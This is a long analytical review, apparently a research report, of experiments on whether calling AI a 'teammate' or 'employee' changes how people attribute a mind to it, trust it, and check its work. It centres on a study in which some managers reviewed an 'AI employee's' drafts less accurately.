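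Surveys like Colombatto and Fleming's couldn't settle whether using AI more causes people to see a mind in it. The experiments above show that exposure can cause a rise within minutes, but not whether the rise lasts. In Kang and colleagues' study, people thought it more likely that an AI could be conscious if they used chatbots more often (a correlation of 0.31) or said they knew more about LLMs (0.34). The second correlation seems to conflict with Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory, which predicts that people will rely less on human comparisons as they learn how a thing works. But these people had chosen how much to use and read about chatbots, so an existing interest in AI minds could explain both correlations.

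### Does plainer wording help?

Plainer descriptions haven't reliably reduced mind attribution. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people who watched a video about next-word prediction or one about useful tasks gave about the same ratings as people who watched no video. Ratings for emotions were already so low that they had little room to fall, but ratings for thinking were in the middle of the scale or higher and didn't fall either.

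Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people a news story that described AI either in human terms or as computation. The wording made no difference to the mental capacities they attributed to LLMs, and with either version they rated ChatGPT's thinking above that of infants and animals. Chen and colleagues' companion video did have an effect, perhaps because it told people outright that LLMs could be like caring friends. A few human metaphors in a news story are easy to overlook, and many readers will have seen them before.

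Describing a product in human terms seems to make little difference to how much people trust it. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) tested this with 16 invented products, such as a language tutor and a legal adviser. Each product had two short pitches, one that used human terms, such as "knows" or "decides", and one that avoided them. Across two studies, 954 people chose repeatedly between two similar products, one with each kind of pitch. They picked the product with the humanlike pitch about 51% of the time, whether they were asked which product they would trust themselves or which would give users better results.

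The results varied somewhat by product. The humanlike pitches did better for personal assistants and for systems that make recommendations, at least when people imagined using the product themselves. In the first of the two studies, the plain pitches did better for drones. But the researchers made many comparisons, so a few of these results could be due to chance. They also didn't ask whether the products seemed to have minds, so the humanlike pitches may have made products seem more capable of thought without making people trust them more.

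A plain explanation of how AI works may still help people check its work. All of Chen and colleagues' participants were less likely to accept Theta's answers when the answers contradicted themselves, but those who had watched the video about next-word prediction were the most careful, agreeing with 57% of the inconsistent answers, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. They were evidently more alert to AI's mistakes without seeing less of a mind in it. For an employer who cares mainly about errors, this modest benefit could be reason enough to explain how the system works.

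These tests changed what people read about AI but did not change the AI's behaviour. A worker may attend a lecture on next-word prediction and then return to a chatbot that still describes itself as "glad" to help. Researchers would learn more by removing the behaviours on Karami and colleagues' list from the AI's output one at a time, and then asking staff separately about agency and experience. Some of the Google employees who disliked their agent's emojis and praise would probably welcome the change, regardless of its effect on mind attribution.

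### Seeing less humanity in people

Machines that seem emotional may also change how people see one another. Kim and McGill found that people who read about the virtual therapist rated human beings in general as slightly less human than those who read about the survey program did (d = 0.21). They were more likely, for instance, to think of a person as "mechanical and cold, like a robot". The diagnostic program, which had raised perceived agency but not experience, didn't have this effect.

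Kim and McGill argue that when a machine appears to have emotions, people see it as closer to human. People still think it has less of a mind than a person does, so grouping it with humans lowers their view of what people are like. Kim and McGill call this effect assimilation.

The effect extended to how people would treat workers. Those who had watched Atlas dance were more willing to support replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and tracking warehouse staff with wristbands than those who had watched it do parkour (an average of 3.04 against 2.64 out of 7, d = 0.38). In another experiment, 280 people read an article saying either that AI had become good at responding to emotions or that it was still poor at it. They then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose which gift card they might win, Amazon or Costco. Of those who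 had read that AI had become good at responding to emotions, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others.

Only the gift-card measure involved a real choice, and it is indirect because people can prefer Amazon for many reasons. But random assignment should have spread those reasons evenly between the groups, and the result is in the same direction as the others. The effects are mostly small. All the participants were online volunteers, and the workers they judged were strangers or imaginary. A manager who has worked with the same people for years has much better information about their humanity than a video of a robot can give. The finding is more worrying when people make decisions about workers they never meet, such as warehouse staff in another city.

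Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) found in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* that seeing a mind in LLMs made people rate their own minds more highly but think of mental attributes as less uniquely human. People may therefore exempt themselves from their conclusions about other people.

Kim and McGill suggest that companies could counter the effect by emphasising a machine's abilities that no person has. When they told some of 451 participants that Atlas had infrared and X-ray vision, the result reversed, and those who watched it dance saw more humanity in people than those who watched it do parkour. A separate group of 308 people attributed about as much of a mind to the robot with or without the extra vision. This approach might protect people's view of their colleagues, but it wouldn't stop them thinking the machine has a mind.

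## Does calling AI a teammate change what workers think it is?

Calling an AI system a "teammate" can make people see more of a mind in it, at least when all they know about it is a short description. In the best experiments so far, students imagining a job attributed more agency and conscious experience to an AI called a "teammate" than to one called a "tool", but there was little difference between "teammate" and "support". When people have worked beside a real robot, describing it in humanlike terms has usually had no measurable effect on how humanlike they found it. Apparently nobody has randomly assigned labels to an AI system that employees were already using and then asked them about its mind.

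### The manager's label and the worker's view

A manager who introduces an AI agent as "the newest member of the team" is choosing its role presentation. Whether staff come to regard it as a teammate is their role perception, which the manager can't choose for them. Much of the favorable evidence about AI teammates concerns perception. *What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, 2026), a survey of 751 employees published in *Human Factors*, found that those who regarded their AI as a teammate also tended to credit it with more of a mind and accept it more readily. The survey can't show what caused what, so this finding alone isn't a good reason for managers to start calling AI a teammate, and doing so won't make a bad system work well.

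The label may not even change how people see the system's role. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) had about 150 people imagine a day's work in recruiting or research with an AI described as either a tool or a teammate, then rate the AI on a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). The average rating was 31 in the teammate group and 28 in the tool group, so both groups evidently saw the AI as mostly a tool, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

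People who saw the AI as more of a teammate did report a much stronger sense of belonging to a team with it, whichever text they had read (a correlation of 0.80). This result is less impressive because the two questionnaires overlap. One included the statement "The AI and I together form a social unit", and the other covered whether the person had a good relationship with the AI. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the two may be measuring the same thing. Neither questionnaire included questions about whether the AI had thoughts or feelings.

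How people see an AI system's role may depend more on what it does than on what it is called. In *Is it me or is it us*, people saw a partly autonomous agent as more of a team member than one with no autonomy, but they didn't see a highly autonomous agent as more of a team member than a partly autonomous one. Once an agent had some independence, how it collaborated and whether it gave humanlike cues mattered more. People also react differently to the same system. In *Cracking the case together* (2026), participants solved a mystery with a Claude model, and their views of it ranged from teammate or colleague to tool.

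### "Teammate" against "support" and "tool"

Harris-Watson and her colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether the label itself changes how much of a mind people see. In Study 2, 485 US undergraduates imagined that a newcomer was joining them and their human teammates. The newcomer was either a person or an AI, and the text called it either a "teammate" or a "support". The researchers chose "support" because people don't normally introduce a new employee as a "tool". The students then rated the newcomer's mind on a scale from 1 to 7:

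| | AI called "support" | AI called "teammate" | Human newcomer, either label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4.35 | 4.68 | 5.87 |
| Conscious experience | 2.56 | 2.73 | 5.91 |

The difference in agency between the two AI labels just missed statistical significance (p = .062), and the difference in conscious experience was well within what chance could produce. So Study 2 offers weak evidence that calling AI a "teammate" rather than "support" makes it seem better at thinking and planning, and no good evidence that it makes AI seem more able to feel.

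The label did not change how the students rated a human newcomer. The researchers suggest this is because people's assumptions about what an AI can do vary much more than their assumptions about a person. If they are right, a label should matter most when a firm announces a new system, and less once staff have seen what it can do.

Study 3 used a sharper contrast. Another 505 undergraduates read about an AI that was joining their team to help with performance management, and the text called it either a "tool" or a "teammate". This time, students attributed more agency and more conscious experience to the AI when it was called a "teammate". The stronger result fits the idea that "support" already suggests some of what "teammate" does, but it could also reflect differences between the students in the two studies.

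In both studies, the researchers excluded nearly half of the students, mostly for failing questions that checked whether they had paid attention and understood the scenario. This makes sense when testing the effect of a single word, which can't affect anyone who didn't notice it. But employees often skim announcements about new software, so many may be more like the excluded students.

### How the label can help and hurt at once

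To measure acceptance in Study 3, the researchers asked the students to rate how useful the AI would be, how easy it would be to interact with, and how much they intended to interact with it. They then split the label's effect on each rating into an indirect and a direct effect. The indirect effect runs through agency. The label makes the AI seem better at thinking and planning, and people who think this also rate it as more useful. The direct effect is what remains after accounting for how much of a mind people saw in the AI.

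Study 2 shows how the calculation works. There the label raised agency by 0.33 points, and each extra point of agency went with roughly 0.36 points more usefulness. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.12. In Study 3 the two kinds of effect had opposite signs:

| Rating | Effect of "teammate" through agency | Direct effect of "teammate" | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
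| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

Effects like these can hide each other. Suppose a firm moves its accounts team to an office that is quieter but further from everyone's home. The quiet makes people happier and the commute makes them less happy, so a survey before and after the move might find no change. Something similar seems to have happened in Study 3, where the label showed no significant relationship with acceptance for two of the three ratings until the researchers accounted for mind attribution.

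The paper concludes that calling AI a teammate may increase acceptance by making people see more of a mind in it. That may be true of one path, but a manager gets the combined effect, which is negative for all three ratings. This total leaves out any effect through conscious experience. On this evidence, a firm that wanted people to find its AI useful would have no reason to prefer "teammate" to "tool". The trust results support the label a little more. Its path through agency raised trust in the AI's reliability (b = 0.15), and its path through conscious experience raised the feeling that the AI cares (b = 0.13).

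Nobody knows what caused the negative direct effect. The researchers suggest that "teammate" may make people worry about their jobs. People may also expect a teammate to need more tact than a tool, which would explain why ease of interaction suffered most. A third possibility is that the label changed the standard people used. The questions in Study 2 contained the label, so students judged how flexible "the teammate" or "the support" would be to interact with. If the questions in Study 3 did too, some students may have judged the AI's usefulness by the standard for a teammate and others by the lower standard for a tool. The negative effects didn't appear consistently across the paper's studies.

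Splitting the effect has a deeper problem. The researchers randomly assigned the label, so they can be fairly confident that it caused any overall difference between the groups. But they measured agency rather than assigning it. Students who like AI may have rated it as both more capable of planning and more useful, even if neither opinion caused the other. Or students may have decided that the AI sounded useful and concluded that it must be clever. Either would make the path through agency look stronger than it is.

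An error in estimating one path also distorts the other, because the two must add up to the label's overall effect. If the label truly had no effect on usefulness through agency, for example, its direct effect would be about −0.17 instead of −0.27. There would then be no benefit from seeing a mind in the AI, and the harm that benefit appeared to offset would be smaller by the same amount.

An experiment that changes mind attribution itself gives better evidence because researchers don't have to infer this step from a correlation. Pauketat and colleagues came closer to this by telling people whether an AI was autonomous or could feel, and found that the ability to feel changed people's reactions more on average. But describing an AI as autonomous may also make it sound more advanced. To explain Study 3, researchers could give an AI one of the two labels and also vary whether they describe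 it as able to set its own goals. If the label works by changing how much agency people think the AI has, it should matter less when they have already been told.

### "Paul" and the "UR-5"

The best evidence from workers comes from factories. In *How Linguistic Framing Affects Factory Workers' Initial Trust in Collaborative Robots*, Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel (2022) had production workers with no practical experience of robots read about one that would soon work beside them. The main analysis covered 145 workers. Kopp (2022) gives the details of the experiment in his German dissertation on trust in robots, *Vertrauen in Roboter und dessen Beeinflussbarkeit durch sprachliches Framing*.

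Some participants read about "Paul", who needs one rest day a year to get fit again and waits politely while his colleagues have breakfast. Others read about the "UR-5", which needs a day's maintenance a year and stays in standstill mode during the break. The researchers also varied the relationship between worker and robot. In the cooperative version, the robot took over the tasks where it could help the worker most, and the text called human beings indispensable to a forward-looking company. In the competitive version, the robot took over the tasks it did better than the worker, and the text called the robot indispensable instead.

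The humanlike description increased trust only when workers saw the relationship as cooperative. Kopp and colleagues think this is because people react differently to being replaced by a person than to being replaced by a machine. A friendly name may therefore not increase trust in a firm whose staff expect layoffs. Before the experiment, Kopp held interviews and workshops with German manufacturers, and fear of losing one's job came up constantly. One expert said that workers who saw a robot take over one task would wonder whether it could take over theirs.

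This experiment measured trust and human likeness, and human likeness is broader than mind attribution. For instance, workers rated whether the robot seemed "inanimate" or "living", and whether its movements seemed mechanical or biological. They could have found the robot more lifelike without thinking it had intentions.

It also can't show what a name does by itself. The text about Paul called him "he", described his actions with active verbs and said he could learn, whereas the text about the UR-5 referred to its sensors and programmed logic. Any of these could have made the difference. It can't isolate the effect of rank either, because the competitive text told workers both that they were inferior to the robot at some tasks and that colleagues had felt under pressure to keep up with it.

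Other evidence suggests that rank could matter. People in Kopp's workshops and interviews expected workers to reject a robot that set the pace of their work. *The Purposeful Presentation of AI Teammates* (Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) found that people accepted an AI teammate with an equal share of the responsibility for a task, but generally felt less secure in their jobs the more responsibility it had. Telling people that co-workers endorsed the AI's abilities, and that they themselves had good past experience of it, reduced the harm. None of these studies compared job titles. The users at Google who called their agent an "intern" chose a low rank for it themselves. With a title like "junior analyst", it might be clearer to staff than with "teammate" that they should check the agent's work. They might also expect it to learn from its mistakes as a junior employee would.

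### When people meet the machine

The effect of a description tends to disappear once people work with the robot. Kopp repeated his experiment with students who built a gearbox with a real robot. The descriptions no longer made a significant difference to how the students saw the robot, but working with it increased their trust considerably. Students differ from factory workers, for example in how much they already know about robots, so working with the robot may not be the only reason the results changed.

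Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, measured mind attribution itself. In an online experiment with just under 80 people, describing a small humanoid robot called NAO in a way that suggested it had a mind raised ratings of its mind from 2.14 to 2.79 out of 5 (d = 0.76). The effect did not appear when people solved a puzzle with NAO in person. The researchers tentatively suggest that a description has less influence in person because it is only a small part of what people experience. Someone sitting across from the robot can also see how it moves and hear it speak.

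Two other laboratory studies had similar results. In Onnasch and Roesler (2019), *Anthropomorphizing Robots*, people read either a humanlike or a functional description of the robot NAO before working with it, and the humanlike description didn't make it seem more humanlike. In the first of two experiments, it made people less willing to donate money to save the robot from malfunctioning. That effect disappeared in the second, when the researchers made clear how useful the robot was for the task. Perhaps the humanlike description distracted people from what the robot was for.

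In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, Roesler (2023) borrowed Kopp's idea and had 51 people solve puzzles with an industrial robot arm. The instructions introduced it either as a colleague called Paul or as a tool called PR-5. People found Paul no more humanlike or trustworthy than PR-5, but they thought they understood better how it worked, rating its transparency at 3.02 out of 4, against 2.59 for PR-5. The two robots were identical and behaved the same way, so any extra understanding was an illusion. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory predicts something like this, because people who treat a machine as a person can explain it with what they already know about people.

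This result is worrying for oversight because a worker who wrongly thinks they understand a system may not notice when it does something odd. But the study measured trust in several ways, and the description clearly changed only this measure, so the result could be due to chance. The study was also small, with about 25 people in each group. An experiment of that size will usually detect a large difference but can easily miss a medium one, so these results don't rule out that the name made Paul seem somewhat more humanlike.

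A much larger experiment did find an effect during real use. In Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025), *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences*, 778 people worked online with a commercial language model that the researchers presented as either a tool or a teammate. People trusted the model more and wrote to it more positively when it was presented as a teammate. Their previous experience with AI still predicted what they thought of it.

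The larger sample may explain why this experiment found an effect and most of the robot studies didn't. A chatbot may also be easier to relabel than a robot arm, because it can talk like a colleague and has no body that makes it look like a machine. But the experiment reported trust and tone, and people can be friendlier to a "teammate" out of courtesy, so it doesn't show that the label made anyone think the model had a mind.

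### Whether to use the word

ISPR's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026) notes that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all recently released tools for managing teams of AI agents, and advertise many of them as digital colleagues.

The case for labels like "teammate" starts from research on human teams. Harris-Watson and her colleagues cite a finding that people are more likely to accept a newcomer's ideas when they share a team identity, even if the only sign of it is a shared name or matching pens and name tags. If this worked for AI, the label could lead staff to take good suggestions more seriously and to share the information an agent needs. The experiment with 778 people is the best evidence for part of this argument, because its participants used a real system and responded to it more warmly.

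But nothing in these experiments shows that the label improved joint work, even where people were friendlier to the AI. Putting AI on a team may not change much about how people see it, either. Shank, Bowen and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Are Perceived as Better, But Weaker, Than Artificial Intelligence*, found that being on a team made no difference to how good or powerful AI seemed. Harris-Watson told Purdue University that when people judge AI, "competence is a lot more important than likability". If so, a firm that wants its staff to accept an agent would do better to fix the agent's mistakes than to call it a teammate.

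Harris-Watson and her colleagues worry that calling AI a teammate could make human team members feel devalued, and that coworkers who disagree about the AI's mind could quarrel over what to call it. They also cite Flathmann and colleagues' 2024 paper as evidence that the label makes people uncomfortable, but the result in that paper is more modest. Calling an AI a tool instead of a teammate had small benefits for job security and willingness to adopt it. This seems to conflict with the later experiment by Flathmann's group, but participants in the earlier study judged an AI they had not yet worked with. People may be wary of an AI teammate before they work with it, then like it well enough if it turns out to be helpful.

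Based on the evidence, I think the strongest objection to calling AI a "teammate" is that the word raises workers' expectations that the system has a mind without changing what it can do.

A worker who is told that an AI agent is a teammate may expect it to notice when a deadline has moved or to speak up when it is unsure. If it does neither, the label has misled them, even if they never thought it could feel.

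Harris-Watson and her colleagues recommend a compromise term, such as "support" or "assistant". They suggest that "support" may make AI seem more capable of thinking and planning than "tool" does, without the risks of "teammate". This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. Study 2 compared "support" with "teammate" and Study 3 compared "tool" with "teammate", so students were never randomly assigned between "support" and "tool". Neither study tested "assistant".

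A firm can also describe an agent in more than one word. If it told the accounts team that the agent matches invoices to purchase orders, often gets partial deliveries wrong and can't approve payments, the team would know much more about what to expect than they would from any of these labels.

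## Do people check work less carefully when an AI employee is said to have done it?

Most managers don't seem to. In the main experiment on the question, telling managers that an "AI employee" rather than an AI tool had drafted some documents made no clear difference to how well they found the errors. But managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisational charts checked the AI employee's work less accurately, asked more often for somebody else to look at it, and held themselves less accountable for it. This result comes from a fairly small part of the sample, though, and the researchers didn't ask whether anyone thought the AI had a mind.

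### The same documents from three authors

Wiles and colleagues ran the experiment with the human resources (HR) and finance managers from their survey of AI on organisational charts. They give the fullest results in a preliminary draft from March 2026, which they have since revised. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) describes a version from 1 July, and a late November post by the blogger Ragnar Heil describes another. Neither revision seems to have changed the main results much.

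The experiment almost certainly ran in January 2026, not January 2025 as the draft says. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), gives the dates as 9 to 16 January 2026, and Boston University's ethics board did not clear the study until December 2025.

Of the 1,261 managers in the survey, 857 came back for the experiment about a week later. The researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budget documents. Each manager received five documents with planted errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as possible.

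The researchers randomly gave each manager one of three introductions. One group read that they had recently started using an AI tool and had drafted the documents with it. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, "your AI employee", which had joined their team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisational chart. The third group read a similar description of Alex, a human employee. Since the documents were identical, any difference in accuracy between the groups must come from the introductions or from chance.

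### How to score a review

Wiles and colleagues scored managers' reviews with a measure called F1, which combines recall, the share of the errors that the manager caught, with precision, the share of the manager's flags that were real errors. They didn't use recall alone because a manager who flags every line of a budget will catch every error in it without reviewing it carefully.

Suppose that a budget report has 40 lines, that 10 of them contain an error, and that three managers review it:

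| Manager | Lines flagged | Errors caught | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Carla | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. For Ana this is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35, or 0.67. A perfect review would score 1. Carla caught everything but scores lowest, because three-quarters of her flags were false alarms.

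The real managers were not very accurate even when they thought the drafts came from a tool. They averaged 0.48 and caught about 41% of the errors, and about 70% of their flags were correct. The time limit may explain some of this, and they might do better at their own desks.

### What the managers did

Across the whole sample, the AI employee introduction had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The differences appeared only when the researchers separated managers by whether their own firm lists AI agents on its charts. This table shows how the results changed when managers read about ALEX-3 instead of an AI tool, with the AI tool group's average as the starting point:

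| | All managers | No AI agents on the firm's charts | AI agents on the firm's charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | −0.004 from 0.48 | +0.015 from 0.49 | −0.069 from 0.44 |
| Asked for further review, with a penalty for asking needlessly | +3 points from 46% | −3 points from 45% | +22 points from 50% |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | −2 points from 59% | No real change from 62% | −9 points from 51% |
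| Accountability assigned to the AI system | +3 points from 14% | +2 points from 12% | +8 points from 19% |

In firms with AI agents on their organization charts, accuracy fell by about 16%. Managers there caught roughly 30% of the errors instead of 37%, and about 62% of their flags were correct instead of 70%. The fall in both figures suggests that managers read less attentively, because stopping early would have reduced the number of errors they caught without making their flags less reliable. However, the evidence that the flags became less reliable is weaker.

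Wiles and colleagues first asked managers whether they wanted further review, with no penalty for requesting it. In the AI tool group, 98% did, so the introduction could hardly have raised the share. The researchers therefore asked again with a reward and a penalty. Managers who requested further review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who didn't request it kept the tickets they had. The table shows the answers to this second question.

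Reading about a human employee did not have the same effect. In firms with AI agents on their organization charts, managers who thought a person had drafted the documents scored about 0.05 higher than those who thought a tool had, and asked for further review about 14 points less often. Both differences are uncertain, but both are in the opposite direction from ALEX-3's. These managers do not seem to have checked less carefully simply because an "employee" had done the work.

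Wiles and colleagues also report formally testing whether the pattern is specific to AI employees by rerunning the analysis with the human employee group as the baseline. This test adds less than it appears to, because changing the baseline leaves the statistical model the same. The figures for how the ALEX-3 effect differs between firms were therefore identical to the third decimal place. The researchers also assumed in that model that the human employee introduction had the same effect in both kinds of firm.

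### Whom the managers held accountable

After the review, managers answered the question "Who do you hold accountable for these documents?" by dividing 100 points among themselves, their team, the AI system, their organisation's leadership and anyone else, a measure of perceived accountability. In firms with AI agents on their charts, managers who read about ALEX-3 gave themselves about 42 points and the AI about 27, while those who read about a tool gave themselves 51 and the AI 19. The ALEX-3 group still held themselves more accountable than anyone else, but by a smaller margin.

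Nobody can discipline ALEX-3 or take it to court. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between who seems responsible and who can be held to account. One manager they interviewed recognised that it made no sense to penalise an AI or withhold its bonus, but still concluded that when it makes a mistake "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Another manager, according to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, works with an AI agent called Kevin, and after an error colleagues ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

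Asking why Kevin made a mistake could be a good way to find a fault, much as an engineer might ask why a pump failed. It becomes a problem if nobody then asks who should have caught the mistake. The survey question can't distinguish these cases because it was about the documents in general and didn't mention any error.

The question also makes it hard to compare ALEX-3 with Alex. Managers who read about the human employee gave their team about 35 points, compared with 21 from those who read about a tool, presumably because Alex belongs to the team. The AI had its own line, so a manager who felt the same about both employees would have had to record that in different places.

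By contrast, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) concludes that pairing an employee with AI can make people hold the employee more responsible for what goes wrong.

### How solid is the subgroup result?

The draft doesn't say how many managers in the experiment work at firms that list AI agents on their charts. If their share was the same as in the survey, 23%, there were about 190, or a little over 60 for each introduction. Only 713 of the 813 managers have an accuracy score, so the fall in accuracy may depend on comparing about 55 managers who read about ALEX-3 with about 55 who read about a tool. Bedard had planned for around 260 managers per group, which suits comparing whole groups much better than comparing a quarter of each.

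With so few people, the size of each effect is very uncertain. The charts in the draft show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the more usual 95%. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives these 95% intervals for firms with AI agents on their charts:

| Effect of reading about ALEX-3 | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | −0.07 | −0.13 to just below 0 |
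| Asked for further review | +22 points | +8 to +36 points |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | −9 points | −18 to −1 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | +8 points | +2 to +15 points |

The rise in requests for further review is the best supported of these results. The fall in accuracy could be nearly twice as large as the estimate, or too small to matter. The evidence that accountability shifted more in these firms than in others is also weak, because the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

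A subgroup effect is also more suspect when the overall effect is zero, because if researchers divide a sample in enough ways, some group will show a difference by luck. The public part of the registration doesn't mention dividing the sample by organisational chart, and the full analysis plan is not public. Heil, who had read the newer version, writes that this was not the main division the researchers had registered in advance.

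The researchers did have a reason to expect the effect in these firms. They argue that a label such as "AI employee" means little in most companies, but that managers take it seriously where the organisation has made it official. They also split the sample by daily AI use, by company size, and by whether the company was a technology firm, and none of these splits produced the same pattern. That makes it less likely that the charts are just a stand-in for companies that are large or keen on AI.

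Even if the effect is real, a firm wouldn't necessarily cause it by adding an agent to its chart. The researchers randomised the introductions, so they can say the introduction changed what these managers did, but they couldn't randomise which firms have AI agents on their charts, and those firms differ from others in many ways. In the survey, 51% of managers at firms with agents on their charts said their leaders present AI as a teammate, compared with 24% elsewhere. 71% had a boss who encouraged them to use AI, compared with 53%, and 43% were below director level, compared with 30%. Any of these differences could make managers more responsive to an introduction like ALEX-3's, and the researchers did not test them.

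Managers at these firms were also more likely to say that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% against 59%). Yet in the AI tool group they scored lower than managers elsewhere (0.44 against 0.49), so managers' own accounts of how carefully they check AI are evidently not a reliable guide here.

The introductions differed in more than the label. Managers in the AI tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Managers might reasonably check a new tool more carefully than a system their team had kept using that long. ALEX-3 also had a name, a boss and a place on the chart, while managers in the tool group read that they had produced the drafts themselves. These details can't be the whole explanation, because Alex the human had the same six months and the same boss, and managers checked his work no worse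 than the tool group checked its drafts. But Alex was also described as "a recent hire", which may have made managers check his work more carefully.

Some managers didn't take in the introduction. Afterwards, about a quarter of those in the AI tool and human employee groups failed to identify correctly who had drafted the documents, compared with 11% in the ALEX-3 group. Wiles and colleagues kept these managers in the analysis, which is the right choice for a fair comparison and, if anything, probably made the effects look smaller.

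### What the coverage left out

Much of the coverage left out the most important qualification, that managers who received the AI employee's documents found fewer errors only in firms with AI agents on their charts. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports the drop in errors found but not this qualification. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of an article by all four researchers and a colleague, also leaves it out and puts the drop at 18%. Dunham and Krass both mention it.

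The percentages vary between accounts. The March draft and the July version give 16%, Heil gives 17% for the July version, and BCG gives 18%. Part of the confusion is that the 16% is a fall in F1, although many accounts describe it as a fall in the number of errors caught. By the March figures, the share of errors caught fell by about 19%. These differences are trivial next to the uncertainty in each number, and the subgroup the figure applies to matters more than the exact percentage.

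Rogelberg also reports that participants in the AI employee group were 7% more worried that AI would replace them and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use it. In the March draft, however, introducing the AI as an employee had no significant effect on worries about job security. The greater worry and lower trust appeared in the earlier survey, among managers whose leaders talk about AI as a teammate or employee. The article seems to have presented a correlation from the survey as a result of the experiment.

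Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that people were in effect becoming lazier because they felt they could shift accountability to the technology. He may be right, but the draft reports no measure of effort, such as how long managers spent on each page, and a manager can read every line and still miss an error.

### Was the extra review wasted?

The March draft suggests that most of the extra requests for further review were necessary, although according to Insights@Questrom, a Boston University site, treating AI as an employee increased "unnecessary escalation". Wiles and colleagues counted a manager's decision as a good match for their performance if the manager asked for further review after catching few errors, or didn't ask after catching many. In firms with AI agents on their org charts, reading about ALEX-3 raised the share of good matches by about 17 percentage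 points, from roughly half.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the managers knew how badly they had done. Their confidence in signing off the documents didn't fall significantly. Most of them caught fewer than half of the errors, so asking for further review was usually the right decision, whatever the reason. A manager who wanted to get rid of the work and one who doubted their own review would both have asked, and both would have gained the three tickets.

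For a firm, it matters more how many errors remain at the end. The researchers didn't observe what a second reviewer would have found, but some arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that the second reviewer catches 37% of whatever errors are left, the same as a manager in these firms who is checking a tool's work:

| | Work from an AI tool | Work from ALEX-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the manager catches, out of 100 | 37 | 30 |
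| Chance of a second review | 50% | 72% |
| Further errors the second reviewer catches, on average | 12 | 19 |
| Total caught | 49 | 49 |

On these assumptions, the extra reviews almost exactly make up for the weaker checking, so the firm gets documents of about the same quality but pays for 22 more reviews per 100 managers. If the second reviewer also thinks of the drafts as an AI employee's work and catches only 30% of the remaining mistakes, the total falls to about 45. If the second reviewer assumes that the manager has already found the serious mistakes, the total could fall further.

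### Checking after a robot

People can also become less attentive when a machine has already checked the work. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 people search pictures of circuit boards for manufacturing defects. Half of them worked alone. The others received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was quite reliable, but it missed five defects. On average, the people who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five, and the people who worked alone found 4.2.

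Both groups appeared to be making an effort. The pictures were blurred until participants moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could see where they looked. Both groups searched almost all of each board, took their time, and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people who worked after the robot looked at the boards less attentively. If this happens in offices, a firm couldn't detect it by recording how long a manager keeps a document open.

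The researchers were testing for social loafing, the tendency of people to put less effort into a task when they share it with others. But the robot's reliability could explain the results equally well. People had good reason to expect few remaining defects, and they may have stopped looking hard for that reason alone, as they would with a good spell-checker. Comparing the robot with a human partner who made the same mistakes would have helped separate the two explanations.

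This experiment also differs from that of Wiles and colleagues in how the work was divided. The robot and the participant both looked for defects, while ALEX-3 wrote documents that the managers checked. Every manager checked a draft, and only the description of its author changed. The circuit-board study shows that people can miss more errors after a machine has already looked for them. It can't show whether the machine's title matters, and it doesn't test whether the participants thought the robot had a mind.

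### Why would an AI employee get less scrutiny?

The managers probably didn't check ALEX-3's work less carefully because they saw a mind in it and trusted it as they would a colleague. The best evidence against this explanation is the human employee group. Alex obviously has a mind, so if seeing a mind made managers check less, they should have checked Alex's work least carefully, and they didn't. The managers in the ALEX-3 group had also never talked to it, and the introduction described it as a generative AI system that produced documents "using natural language processing", which gave them little reason to imagine that it had a mind.

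A subtler version could still be true, in which managers expect ALEX-3 to have a colleague's judgement and a computer's accuracy. Other experiments give this little support so far. Chen and colleagues' companion video made people see more of a mind in chatbots but didn't clearly make them more likely to accept a chatbot's answers, though nobody had to sign off those answers.

Sharing the task explains the circuit board results better than the budget results, because the managers were the only reviewers during the 20 minutes and were asked about further review only afterwards. They could still have assumed that someone else would look at the documents later, as often happens in a large company, but managers in the other groups could have assumed this too.

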